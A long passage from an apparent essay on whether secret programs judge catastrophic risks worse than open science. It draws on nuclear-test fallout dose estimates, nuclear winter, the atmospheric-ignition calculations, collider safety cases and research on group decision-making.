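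His main technical argument was that the CEA had tried to be "reasonably" pessimistic. It had used surveys of diet and habits made during the tests, and had deliberately not set every input to its worst value because hardly anyone would have lived that way. This is a fair objection to the new upper bound for Papeete, which combines the highest deposit with the most contaminated vegetables. It is a weaker objection to the correction at Mahina, where the CEA had left out fallout that monitors had measured.

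Demoment also cited the IAEA's approval of the method, but its reviewers had taken the CEA's data and calculations on trust.

He was more persuasive about secrecy. The CEA will never publish the full composition of a cloud just after an explosion, because an expert could use it to learn how the bomb was built. But for the six tests, it had released the proportions of a few dozen radioactive substances in the cloud as it reached inhabited islands, and he said a dose calculation needed nothing more. He argued that Philippe had been able to check the estimates because these inputs were now public. If he is right, the CEA could have allowed a proper check in 2006 without revealing how the bomb was built. Philippe and colleagues still could not fully verify the estimates for two of the other tests because key records remained closed.

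Besides making technical arguments, the CEA printed 5,000 copies of a booklet in 2022 and flew a team to Polynesia to promote its account, according to *France spent €90,000 countering research into impact of Pacific nuclear tests*, a reprinted press report in Islands Business. The booklet said that *Toxique* was written without "the same level of expertise". Demoment's predecessor called the work careless, and critics at the CEA said it had extrapolated the data on Centaure, as a member of an earlier inquiry recalled at an Assemblée nationale hearing. The CEA told reporters that the booklet was factual and meant to help Polynesians understand the tests.

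The 2025 hearing also covered officials' decision not to warn Tahitians about Centaure's cloud, a decision that had little to do with miscalculation. Officials knew soon after the explosion that the cloud was off course, and they had about 48 hours before it reached Tahiti. Demoment said that they estimated the likely doses, found them well below the accident limits of the day, and discussed whether to tell the public. He thought they decided against it because they feared panic. Tahitians therefore had no chance to avoid fresh vegetables or milk that week.

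### A third estimate, and a law without a threshold

France's nuclear safety authority, which doesn't design weapons, has made its own estimate for Centaure. ASNR's *Evaluation de l’exposition radiologique des populations tahitiennes aux retombées atmosphériques* (2025) uses a different method, a computer model of how radioactive substances move from the air into soil, grass, milk and vegetables, checked against the 1974 measurements. It gives average doses over the following year, from 0.4 millisieverts for adults and teenagers at Taravao to 5.6 for small children at Hitiaa. The authority did not work out the uncertainty precisely and advised readers to rely only on the orders of magnitude. It found that its results were of the same order as the CEA's and Philippe and colleagues'.

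Both sides could take comfort from that. But the CEA had described its figures as somewhat pessimistic, and its estimate for small children at Hitiaa was 5.3 millisieverts, slightly less than the safety authority's average. The CEA counted only six months of exposure, though most of the dose came in the first weeks. Given the uncertainties, the two estimates are practically the same, so the CEA's figure for that district shows little sign of a safety margin.

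The third estimate is not fully independent either. Most of the 1974 instruments measured total radioactivity without identifying the substances, so the authority used the CEA's theoretical breakdown of the cloud. If that breakdown is wrong, both estimates contain the same error. The authority also assumed at first that all the iodine in the air was attached to particles, because the filters had caught only iodine in that form. But most of the airborne iodine after the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents had turned out to be gas, so the authority did a second calculation with four times as much iodine in the air.

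This work also took a long time to reach the public, though it wasn't secret. The authority's predecessor did the calculations in spring 2021 and showed them to CIVEN in July 2022. Its director ordered a written report only after the study came up at a parliamentary hearing in May 2024.

According to Islands Business, officials from the safety authority told the inquiry that nobody could prove that people had received less than the threshold. At another Assemblée nationale hearing, a member of the inquiry noted that CIVEN's own vice-president had called the threshold arbitrary and unscientific. The inquiry voted on its report behind closed doors on 10 June 2025 (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2025)). The inquiry concluded that the threshold, like the earlier "negligible risk" rule, had worked as a budgetary lock that unjustly excluded victims, in the words of the Sénat's *Indemnisation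 des victimes des essais nucléaires menés entre 1960 et 1996* (2026).

Parliament then removed dose estimates from compensation decisions. On 1 December 2026 the deputies gave final approval to a new compensation law, after the government tried and failed to rewrite much of it (LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires*, 2026). The law abolishes the exposure threshold and reopens rejected claims, though it tightens some residence conditions in Polynesia (Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français*, 2026). It could cost €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years (Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie*, 2026). The state paid €108 million between 2010 and 2025.

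The CEA's low number seems more likely to have come from carelessness that favored the agency than from design, though the documents do not settle it. With that much money involved, the CEA had an interest in a low number, and its campaign against *Toxique* shows how much it cared. But it made the calculations four years before the compensation law and twelve years before the 1-millisievert test, and an agency trying to keep Papeete below that limit would not have published a figure of 1.19 millisieverts for small children.

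Secrecy hid the original mistakes but probably did not cause them, because the CEA had access to the 1974 records. The 2006 studies cited no sources, and the records stayed classified until 2013, so an outsider could not have noticed that a day's fallout was missing. Once researchers had the files, they could correct the Papeete estimate without new science, mostly by multiplication, but they needed a modern wind model for the islands where nobody had taken measurements.

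### Iodine in Nevada's milk

In the United States, an insider was the first to show how badly the official picture understated one kind of radiation dose. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set off about a hundred nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. Its monitors focused on radiation from fallout on the ground, which they could measure with portable instruments. They paid much less attention to iodine-131, a form of iodine that loses half its radioactivity every eight days.

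Iodine-131 reaches people mainly through fresh milk. A cow grazes a large area of pasture every day, and some of the iodine that has settled there passes into her milk. The body collects iodine in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. A young child's thyroid is much smaller than an adult's, so the same glass of milk gives the child's thyroid a larger dose.

An outdoor radiation reading can miss most of the dose to the thyroid. In *Dose assessment methods used to evaluate the radiation exposures from nuclear testing*, Bouville and Drozdovitch (2021) report that adults on Rongelap, an atoll which the Bravo test contaminated, received about 1,600 milligrays (a measure of the energy the body absorbs) from radiation outside the body. Fallout that they swallowed or breathed in gave their thyroids another 7,600. Scientists could reconstruct this internal dose because someone had collected urine samples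 about two weeks after the test.

The danger from milk was public knowledge well before the Nevada tests ended. By the mid-1950s, researchers had published findings of fallout iodine in the thyroids of American cattle. In October 1957, after a reactor fire at Windscale, the British government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Two years later Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, published a calculation of the thyroid doses infants were getting from fallout in milk.

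Harold Knapp, a mathematician in the AEC's fallout studies branch, took up the question in the early 1960s. The commission had hardly any measurements of iodine in milk from the years of heaviest testing, but it had outdoor radiation readings for many places and tests. Knapp used the few cases with both to work out how much iodine in milk went with a given outdoor reading, then applied that relationship to earlier tests. For infants who drank local milk in St. George, Utah, after a test in May 1953, he estimated thyroid doses of 1,200 to 4,400 milligrays. The outdoor readings alone had suggested a dose of a few tens of milligrays.

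Knapp's superiors did not welcome the result, and Gordon Dunning, a senior safety official at the AEC, disputed the analysis and resisted publication. The commission had a panel of scientists review the paper, which came out in 1963 after months of internal argument. Knapp's estimate was uncertain because it rested on a ratio from a few places, and his critics had legitimate questions. But the commission had spent a decade assuring people in Utah that the tests were safe, and it had not collected the milk samples that could have proved him wrong.

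Nobody produced a full national estimate for another three decades. Bouville and Drozdovitch note that assessments of doses near test sites were generally not available in the open literature. In 1979 the Department of Energy began gathering the scattered fallout records and making them public. Congress ordered a study of iodine-131 in 1983, and the National Cancer Institute published it in 1997. It covered 90 tests and every county in the contiguous United States. The average thyroid dose across a population of about 160 million was around 20 milligrays. In the worst-affected counties, some as far away as Montana and Idaho, the average was between 90 and 160 milligrays. Young children typically received three to seven times the average for their county.

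These doses were far smaller than Knapp's figure for St. George, but a small dose to so many people can cause many illnesses. Charles Land, a scientist at the institute, estimated that they would cause about 49,000 extra thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of those exposed, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000.

In the first years of testing, scientists still knew little about how radioactive iodine reached people through milk, but that does not explain the failures after 1957. The AEC's interest in reassuring the public better explains why it was reluctant to look for iodine and resisted when Knapp, its own employee, found it. Secrecy explains little of this, because journals had already described the milk route and Knapp had a clearance. Classification and scattered records then made it hard for outsiders to repeat his work. Some of the delay had more ordinary causes, since the National Cancer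 Institute had no weapons program to protect and its study still took fourteen years.

### Smoke from burning cities

Nuclear winter is the most surprising of these cases, because outsiders found a hazard that official studies had not estimated at all. By 1980, after more than thirty years of research on the effects of nuclear weapons, much of it secret, governments knew a great deal about blast and fallout but had not established that smoke from burning cities might darken the sky and cool whole continents.

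Official studies had considered how nuclear war might affect the climate. In 1966 the RAND researcher E. S. Batten examined possible effects on the weather, mainly from dust. In a 1975 study for the government's arms control agency, the National Academy of Sciences considered a war of 10,000 megatons. It concluded that the dust would have about the same effect as a large volcanic eruption such as Krakatoa, and that damage to the ozone layer was the greater danger. It did not calculate the effect of smoke, which matters more because soot is black and absorbs sunlight that dust would mostly scatter.

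Paul Crutzen and John Birks came across the problem of smoke in 1982, while writing about the atmosphere after a nuclear war for *Ambio*, an environmental journal. They had expected to write about ozone, but instead they estimated that fires in a million square kilometers of forest, along with burning cities and oil wells, could produce enough smoke to cut noon sunlight over much of the Northern Hemisphere by at least half, and perhaps by more than 99%.

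The following year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first calculation of the cooling, in *Science*. Several of them had studied dust storms on Mars and volcanic eruptions on Earth, and they adapted the kind of model used in that work. They estimated how much would burn, how much smoke would rise, and how much sunlight would get through the smoke. In many of their scenarios, temperatures in the interior of continents fell to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. One scenario used only 100 megatons, a small part of the world's arsenals, but aimed them all at cities.

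The crude model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the winds and the warmth of the oceans. Other scientists soon tried the problem with three-dimensional models. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that summer temperatures over northern land would fall by about 12°C on average, roughly a third of the drop in the first study's main scenario. They thought human extinction was now very unlikely, but a cooling of that size in July would still ruin harvests. Scientists found this serious overestimate in less than three years, using published assumptions that anyone could change.

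Later studies revised the estimates again. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues found with a modern climate model that sunlight would heat the soot and lift it high into the stratosphere, where it would stay for years. In their model, 150 million tons of soot lowered the global average temperature by 7 to 8°C. In 2018, Los Alamos scientists led by Jon Reisner challenged a related claim about a smaller war. Their simulation of a city fire showed little soot reaching the stratosphere. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated district contained too little to burn, and much of the disagreement is about fuel and fire behavior rather than climate.

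A National Academies committee reviewed the effects of nuclear war for Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), from the choice of targets through fires and smoke to climate, crops and people. It found large uncertainties at every step, especially in how much material would burn and how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for long. The committee took the danger of severe effects seriously but did not endorse a single figure for the cooling. It recommended more research on fires and systematic comparisons between models.

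Some of the delay before 1982 had scientific causes. Computer models of soot and climate were poor in the 1960s, and the work on Mars and volcanoes came later. But it was already well known that nuclear weapons set cities on fire, and a rough estimate of the smoke could have been made by hand. Lynn Eden's history *Whole World on Fire* (2004) explains why American planners neglected a related problem, fire damage. They had good methods for predicting blast damage and built their routines around them, and for decades they left fire damage out because they considered it too unpredictable. This neglect came more from habit than from classification, and Eden did not find that anyone was hiding the answer.

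Outside scientists needed no secret data to find nuclear winter, and nothing prevented them from looking for it in the 1960s, but they missed it for almost as long as scientists at the weapons laboratories did. The advantage of open science was that atmospheric chemists and planetary scientists could take up the question on their own. Nobody running a weapons-effects program had thought to ask them.

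## What have closed programs judged correctly, and what has open science got wrong?

In the summer of 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, a few of the physicists planning it wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They concluded in secret that it would not, and every later check has supported their answer. This is probably the best evidence that a closed program can judge a catastrophic risk well. Physicists working in the open, by contrast, ran a particle collider for five years on a published safety argument before anyone noticed a flaw in it.

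### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

About eight physicists, meeting under Oppenheimer at Berkeley, were discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make nuclei of heavy hydrogen fuse and release still more energy. Edward Teller asked what would happen to the air. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and if each burst of fusion heated the surrounding air enough to start another, the fire would spread around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater raised the same worry about the oceans.

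Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was in the Berkeley group and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer called the idea of a bomb igniting the atmosphere a terrible possibility and went to tell Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory. According to the magazine Nautilus, Compton drove Oppenheimer to a lake where they could talk in secret. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". His result soon satisfied Teller, and Oppenheimer too when he returned. At Los Alamos, Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in much more detail.

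Bethe was remembering events from almost fifty years earlier, and by then he thought the idea "absolute nonsense", so he may have understated how long the doubts lasted. Still, the group handled the question sensibly, because the man who was worried spoke up and the colleague who knew most about fusion checked his concern.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report dated August 1946. The report came more than a year after the first test, so its reasoning may differ from what people relied on in July 1945. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, and they found that the loss was always larger.

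"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, made pessimistic assumptions where the facts were unknown. For example, it assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided. These assumptions left an uncomfortably thin margin of safety at the most extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures. The report also found that radiation passing through a large fireball would draw extra energy out of the hot gas, which would help stop the reaction.

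Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they could not rule out a more complicated kind of burning, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Ord and colleagues later asked safety assessors to express this kind of doubt about their own arguments.

### The argument in public

The public could read the conclusion before the secret report was written. In early 1946 the Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs at Bikini, one of them underwater, and worried scientists were writing to Bethe. One of them, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. In March, Bethe (1946) answered such fears in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

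Bethe argued that most of a bomb's weight is inert material that absorbs heat, so the air or water around the bomb stays much cooler than the center of a star. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and even there the fastest of the important reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. A star also keeps its heat because radiation escapes from it slowly, whereas a small hot region in cold water loses its heat almost at once. He admitted that scientists knew the temperatures inside stars partly from theory, so he treated the stars only as supporting evidence. He also wrote that any improved bomb would need a fresh assessment before its first test.

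A reader could follow nearly all of this without knowing how a bomb worked, which helps explain why the closed program got the answer right. The physics was largely in textbooks, and the people who knew it best already worked in the program. At Oak Ridge, by contrast, the danger depended on where workers had stacked the boxes.

The government kept the 1946 report classified until February 1973, and a rumor grew in the meantime. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported that he had gone ahead only after calculating that the odds of disaster were low enough. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the figure as three in a million, and Horgan gives it as one in three million. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had not calculated a probability. According to Bethe, Compton never saw Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations. If Bethe was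 right, one of the project's most senior scientists learned of the danger in 1942 and was never properly told why it was not real.

H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist in Chicago, revived Buck's story in the *Bulletin* in November 1975 and called for someone to redo the calculation on a modern computer. Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

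By then Livermore had done what Dudley wanted, and its director described the result in a letter to a government official, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). Batzel was scornful of Dudley's grasp of physics, but his staff had taken the question seriously enough to choose assumptions that made a runaway reaction more likely. They assumed a bomb several times more powerful than any ever built and reaction rates well above the measured ones. In the calculation, the air stopped burning almost immediately, after adding less than 3% to the energy of the explosion. The reaction also died out in a model sea with over a hundred times the real amount of heavy hydrogen.

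As a weapons laboratory, Livermore was hardly neutral, but physicists had recently measured collisions between nitrogen nuclei, and the results agreed well with the theory Bethe had used. The measurements supplied some of the experimental support missing in 1946. In 1979 two Livermore scientists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a full analysis in an open physics journal and reached the same conclusion. Dudley was wrong about the danger, but his article led to a better calculation.

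These later checks are the main evidence that the wartime physicists were right. The atmosphere's survival is weaker evidence, because nobody would be alive to notice if they had been wrong.

### The comparison with Castle Bravo

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the wartime physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously but is not sure that they managed the risk successfully. Nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, and the scientists wanted the bomb, so they had a motive to find it safe. Ord contrasts their success with Castle Bravo, where Los Alamos scientists made a serious error in a calculation they had worked on for much longer and with more knowledge of fusion. He thinks that people taking a risk on behalf of all humanity should be at least 99% sure they have made no major error, and he doubts that the physicists of 1942 could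 have been. He suggests that a separate team could have analyzed the problem to see whether it independently found the same reasons for safety.

Ord used the story that the Bravo designers overlooked a lithium-7 reaction in their own fuel, but Bates and Chadwick have since called that story false. If it were true, it would be a close precedent for overlooking a reaction in the air. The comparison is weaker without it, because an unidentified error somewhere in a complicated yield calculation is a much looser precedent.

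The two problems also required different degrees of accuracy. The Bravo designers had to predict a number, and an error of a factor of two or three spoiled the prediction. The wartime physicists had only to show that burning air loses energy faster than it gains it. For any air that a real bomb could heat, the gap was so wide that an error of that size would not have changed the conclusion. But nobody knew how wide the gap was before doing the calculation, so Ord is still right that a second team would have been worth having.

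The German nuclear project, another closed program, may have done less to answer a similar question. Ord quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of keeping a fission reaction under control. Speer said he never got a final answer. His memoirs are self-serving, so this is weak evidence.

### A published safety case with a hole in it

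In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, reporters asked whether it might destroy the planet. The collider smashes atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some physicists had speculated that such collisions could make a strangelet, a lump of hypothetical matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. A collision might also cause vacuum decay, in which empty space tips into a more stable state and the change spreads outward at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.

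The main published argument for safety was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. Arnon Dar and colleagues turned this into a numerical estimate, which became a key part of RHIC's safety case. They allowed for debris from a head-on collision in a machine moving more slowly than debris from a cosmic-ray collision, which gives it more chance to do harm. They put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

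Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which makes a figure like 2 in a billion hard to take literally.

In 2005 the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in treating Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so every observer would see a long record of safety even in a universe where the disasters were common. The flaw matters most for vacuum decay, which leaves nobody to see it, whereas a distant star that had turned into strange matter might still be visible from Earth.

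Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by looking at when the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, few planets would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed fairly late, as one would expect if disasters are rare. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year. The published argument was faulty, but on their analysis its conclusion was correct and the real risk was even lower. Their repair relies on a model of how fast planets formed, which could also be wrong.

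The physicist Adrian Kent had found other problems in 2004. Different versions of the paper by Dar and colleagues misstated the risk, as did Brookhaven's own report. Ord and colleagues allow that these may have been typesetting mistakes, but they affected the numbers readers cared about most. Kent also objected to calling such risks negligible. Over ten years of operation, the bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million. That meant up to 120 expected deaths among the 6 billion people on Earth, which regulators would not ignore in other industries.

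Because the safety case was public, these critics could examine it without being invited. A laboratory choosing a cleared panel on nuclear collisions would probably not have thought to include a philosopher who worked on reasoning from one's own existence, but the safety case lacked that expertise. Their criticism came in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. If the gap had hidden a real danger, the correction would have been useless, whereas the secret assessment of 1942 was made before any bomb existed.

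### The collider at Geneva

The safety argument was longer for the next collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how physicists kept changing their reasons for thinking that the LHC could not destroy the Earth with a black hole.

| Year | The state of the argument |
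|---|---|
| 1999 | Physicists say that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole |
| 2001 | Two teams of theorists show that, on some assumptions, the LHC could |
| 2003 | A CERN group replies that any such black hole would quickly evaporate |
| 2004 | A pioneer of the theory of evaporation questions whether it happens |
| 2008 | A new study argues for safety even if black holes do not evaporate |

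Johnson, a law professor, thinks the sequence could be a sign that CERN started from the answer it wanted. All five members of its 2008 safety group came from CERN's theory division, and one had co-written the study the group relied on. The study's other author was expecting a visiting post there. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who had worked on a safety report, told a magazine in 2010 that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Publishing an argument does little to make its first reviewers independent, and independent experts would have been hard to find in this case, since half the world's particle physicists use CERN's facilities, according to CERN.

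But the same sequence also shows that published criticism improved the case for safety. Each time a theorist undermined that case, CERN had to find a better one, and the 2008 study was much stronger than the assurance of 1999. Ord and colleagues describe the study as three successive arguments, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail. Several theories imply that small black holes evaporate. If they don't, they probably cannot shed their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Even so, Ord and colleagues did not think the study should settle the question of a risk to the whole planet.

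Johnson also describes a more ordinary failure, in which one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a 2007 test because its designers had got a simple balance of forces wrong. The design was not a military secret, yet four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the mistake. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built the unit, said he was dumbfounded that the reviews had not caught it.

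### How many errors do reviewers catch?

In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues tested how well reviewers at the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, catch errors. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 of the journal's reviewers. On the first paper, the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors, or about 29%. Some of the reviewers then received training, which barely helped. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

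If each reviewer catches 29% of the major errors, two independent reviewers would miss about half of them, and five would still miss about 18%. These numbers are a reason to doubt that peer review would have caught the mistakes of a secret program. But they come from medical papers, and the experiment did not compare open review with review inside a secret program. A weapons scientist with the raw data and a month to study it might catch more errors than a doctor reading a manuscript in the evening, or might catch fewer if the author were his boss.

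Many errors get into print. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *BMJ* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. Any advantage of open science must therefore come mainly after publication, when other people try to use a result and find that it does not work. Correction can be quick, as with the first estimates of nuclear winter, or very slow. Biologists believed for more than thirty years that human cells have 48 chromosomes, although anyone with a good microscope could have counted 46. A bug in a standard Java search routine lasted nine years because the routine failed only on very long lists.

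### Which cases reach the record

Historians cannot simply count and compare the failures of closed programs and open science, because they do not see a representative sample of either.

Closed programs look worse than they were because people hear about their work mostly through disasters. Bravo became notorious because its fallout reached people. Had the fallout landed only on empty ocean, the failed forecast might have interested nobody outside the task force. Accurate forecasts attract even less attention. The good prediction of the Mike test's yield now appears mainly as background to Bravo, and the atmospheric-ignition study is famous for the spectacular disaster it considered rather than for its sound calculations.

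Other effects make closed programs look better. A wrong estimate often does no visible harm because the accident happens not to occur, and if the file also stays closed, no one counts the error. Some government may still be hiding a failure, as the Soviet Union once hid the Kyshtym explosion. The largest errors would be missing from any history, since no one would have survived to record a program that ignited the atmosphere. Tegmark and Bostrom make a similar point about planets, which can have observers only if they have not been destroyed. This effect would equally hide the error of an open program that destroyed the world.

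Selective declassification could make closed programs look better or worse than they were. Officials may prefer to release records that flatter their agency, while journalists and victims' lawyers ask for the embarrassing ones. Open science is also at a disadvantage in any count of errors, because journals publish its corrections.

A hypothetical example shows how selective disclosure can distort a closed program's apparent error rate. Suppose that a program makes 200 safety judgments and gets 10 of them wrong. The public learns about 6 of the mistakes and only 4 of the 190 sound judgments. The error rate among the known cases is 60%, but the real rate is 5%. Now suppose that 20 of the undisclosed judgments counted as sound were also wrong, but never caused an accident and never came out. The real error rate is then 15%, but the public record is the same.

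A fair comparison of closed programs and open science would use all the estimates that each made before the outcome was known, or a random sample of them. The American atmospheric tests, of which there were about two hundred, could supply estimates from closed programs. If the government released the predicted yield and fallout forecast for each test, researchers could work out how often the predictions failed and by how much. For estimates that no event ever tested, such as the chance of an accidental detonation, independent experts would have to rework a random selection, including many that nobody has reason to doubt.

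A comparable record for open science is harder to assemble. It would need published estimates of similar difficulty from about the same time, scored by the same rules, but nobody was publishing yield predictions for hydrogen bombs. Closed programs also take on unusually difficult and hurried work, so they might make more mistakes than open science even if secrecy did no harm. Experimenters can avoid both problems by giving randomly assigned groups the same task and recording every answer.

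## Does working in secret make people judge worse?

Psychologists have run experiments on group judgment for decades, but hardly any of them varied secrecy itself. Most varied conditions that secrecy tends to create, such as isolation from outsiders or facts divided among the members. Groupthink, the most famous theory in the field, has weaker support than the less famous finding that groups tend to discuss facts all their members already know and neglect facts only one member knows.

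### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

The American psychologist Irving Janis published his theory of groupthink in 1971, by which he meant a cohesive group's drive for agreement overriding its appraisal of alternatives. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) describes the conditions Janis thought dangerous. A close-knit group works apart from outside experts and searches little for information. Its leader pushes a favored plan, and its members are under so much stress that they see little hope of finding a better one.

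Janis expected members of such a group to feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and stereotype their opponents. They would keep doubts to themselves, and some would become "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group would consider few alternatives, favor facts that suit it, and fail to examine the risks of the plan it prefers.

A closed program's rules create one of these causes by keeping outside experts away. The others have less to do with secrecy. For example, a university laboratory that publishes everything can still have a domineering head.

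Janis's best-known example was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy and his advisers had accepted some very poor assumptions, including that the invaders could escape to the mountains if the landing failed. The mountains were about 80 miles away across swamps. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed the plan in private memos but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert told Schlesinger to stop pressing his objections because the president had made up his mind, which Janis saw as a clear case of mindguarding.

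Need-to-know rules kept the Bay of Pigs plan from the CIA's own intelligence analysts and the State Department's Cuba specialists, so the officials who designed the invasion also judged its chances. According to an internal CIA history that surfaced in 2005, a CIA task force had concluded in November 1960 that a force of this kind could not hold a beach without the Pentagon's help. No record shows that anyone told Kennedy. He later told a *New York Times* editor that the paper might have saved him from a colossal mistake if it had printed more of what it knew.

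These facts fit Janis's theory, but they also fit a simpler account in which the president lacked information that other officials had. Clark McCauley, a psychologist who reanalyzed the case in 1989, concluded that some of the advisers had gone along with the plan without privately believing in it. Janis had mostly described people who came to believe in it. The difference matters for a closed program, because asking advisers about their doubts might bring those doubts out, but only if the advisers haven't already been persuaded.

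### How the theory has fared

Turner and Pratkanis noted that by 1998 researchers had published fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink, about one a year. They found no study that confirmed the whole chain from causes through symptoms to bad decisions. They thought it ironic that so many textbooks had accepted a theory about premature agreement on such thin evidence.

Janis considered cohesion the most important cause of groupthink, but experiments have mostly not supported this. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies in which experimenters made groups more cohesive by, for example, putting friends together or offering a prize to the best group. Most found little or no effect, and in several the cohesive groups censored themselves less than the others. An analysis combining nine experiments found no overall link between cohesion and decision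 quality.

The evidence that directive leadership harms group deliberation is much stronger. Groups whose leaders pushed a solution usually mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer alternatives. In one experiment, these groups tended to adopt the leader's solution even though their members privately agreed with it less.

Laboratory evidence on insulation, the cause of groupthink that matters most here, is very limited. Esser found only one study, and its results were mixed. Insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable than other groups and consulted experts more often, which he did not predict.

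A few experiments have produced the poor decisions that the theory is supposed to explain. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues had members of some groups wear group labels and discuss what they had in common. The researchers also told some groups that if they performed poorly, a videotape of their performance would be shown in training classes. Groups given both the shared identity and the threat made poor decisions, but so did groups given neither.

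Historical cases give groupthink theory more support. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters describe ten government decisions using a standard set of statements, then compared the descriptions with an ideal pattern of groupthink. The results matched how Janis had sorted his cases into good and bad decisions. Faults in the group's structure and procedures predicted the push for agreement, while cohesion and stress did not. McCauley likewise found that the best predictors were insulation, a leader who promoted his own plan, and members with similar backgrounds.

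Everyone who produced this evidence knew how the decisions had turned out, which weakens it. Historians tend to describe the meetings before a fiasco as closed-minded, so raters who rely on their books will find closed-mindedness. Later work has not settled the matter. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, with mixed results.

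The theory therefore cannot show that secrecy makes groups judge worse, though it gives some reason to worry about a closed program whose director has already announced the answer. It also fits some of the nuclear cases poorly. Before Castle Bravo, for instance, staff argued in writing about whether the debris would stay in the stratosphere.

### Facts that nobody puts together

Groups can also fail when every member is open-minded and no leader is pressing them. Stasser and Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), with an experiment that psychologists have since repeated in many forms. Students met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. Candidates B and C each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral, so A was the best choice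 when all the facts were considered.

In some groups, every student read everything about all three candidates. In others, Stasser and Titus divided up the facts. Each student learned all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each student. In one version, each student also learned all four of B's good points and just one of the bad ones. B therefore looked best to most individuals, but the four students together had every fact needed to see that A was better. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*. In another version, Stasser and Titus gave half of each group facts that favored B and the other half facts that favored C, hoping that disagreement would bring out more information.

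| How the facts were divided | Students who preferred A before talking | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Divided, with most students led toward B | 25% | 24% |
| Divided, with students split between B and C | 21% | 12% |

Discussion hardly helped. The students did not combine what they knew, even though Stasser and Titus had warned them that others in the group might have different information. Afterward they remembered more of the winner's good points than before, but they had all known most of those points from the start. Disagreement did not help either. All seven groups that found the right answer when the facts were divided among members included at least two students who had favored A before the discussion.

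Probability explains part of this. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has about a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already favor.

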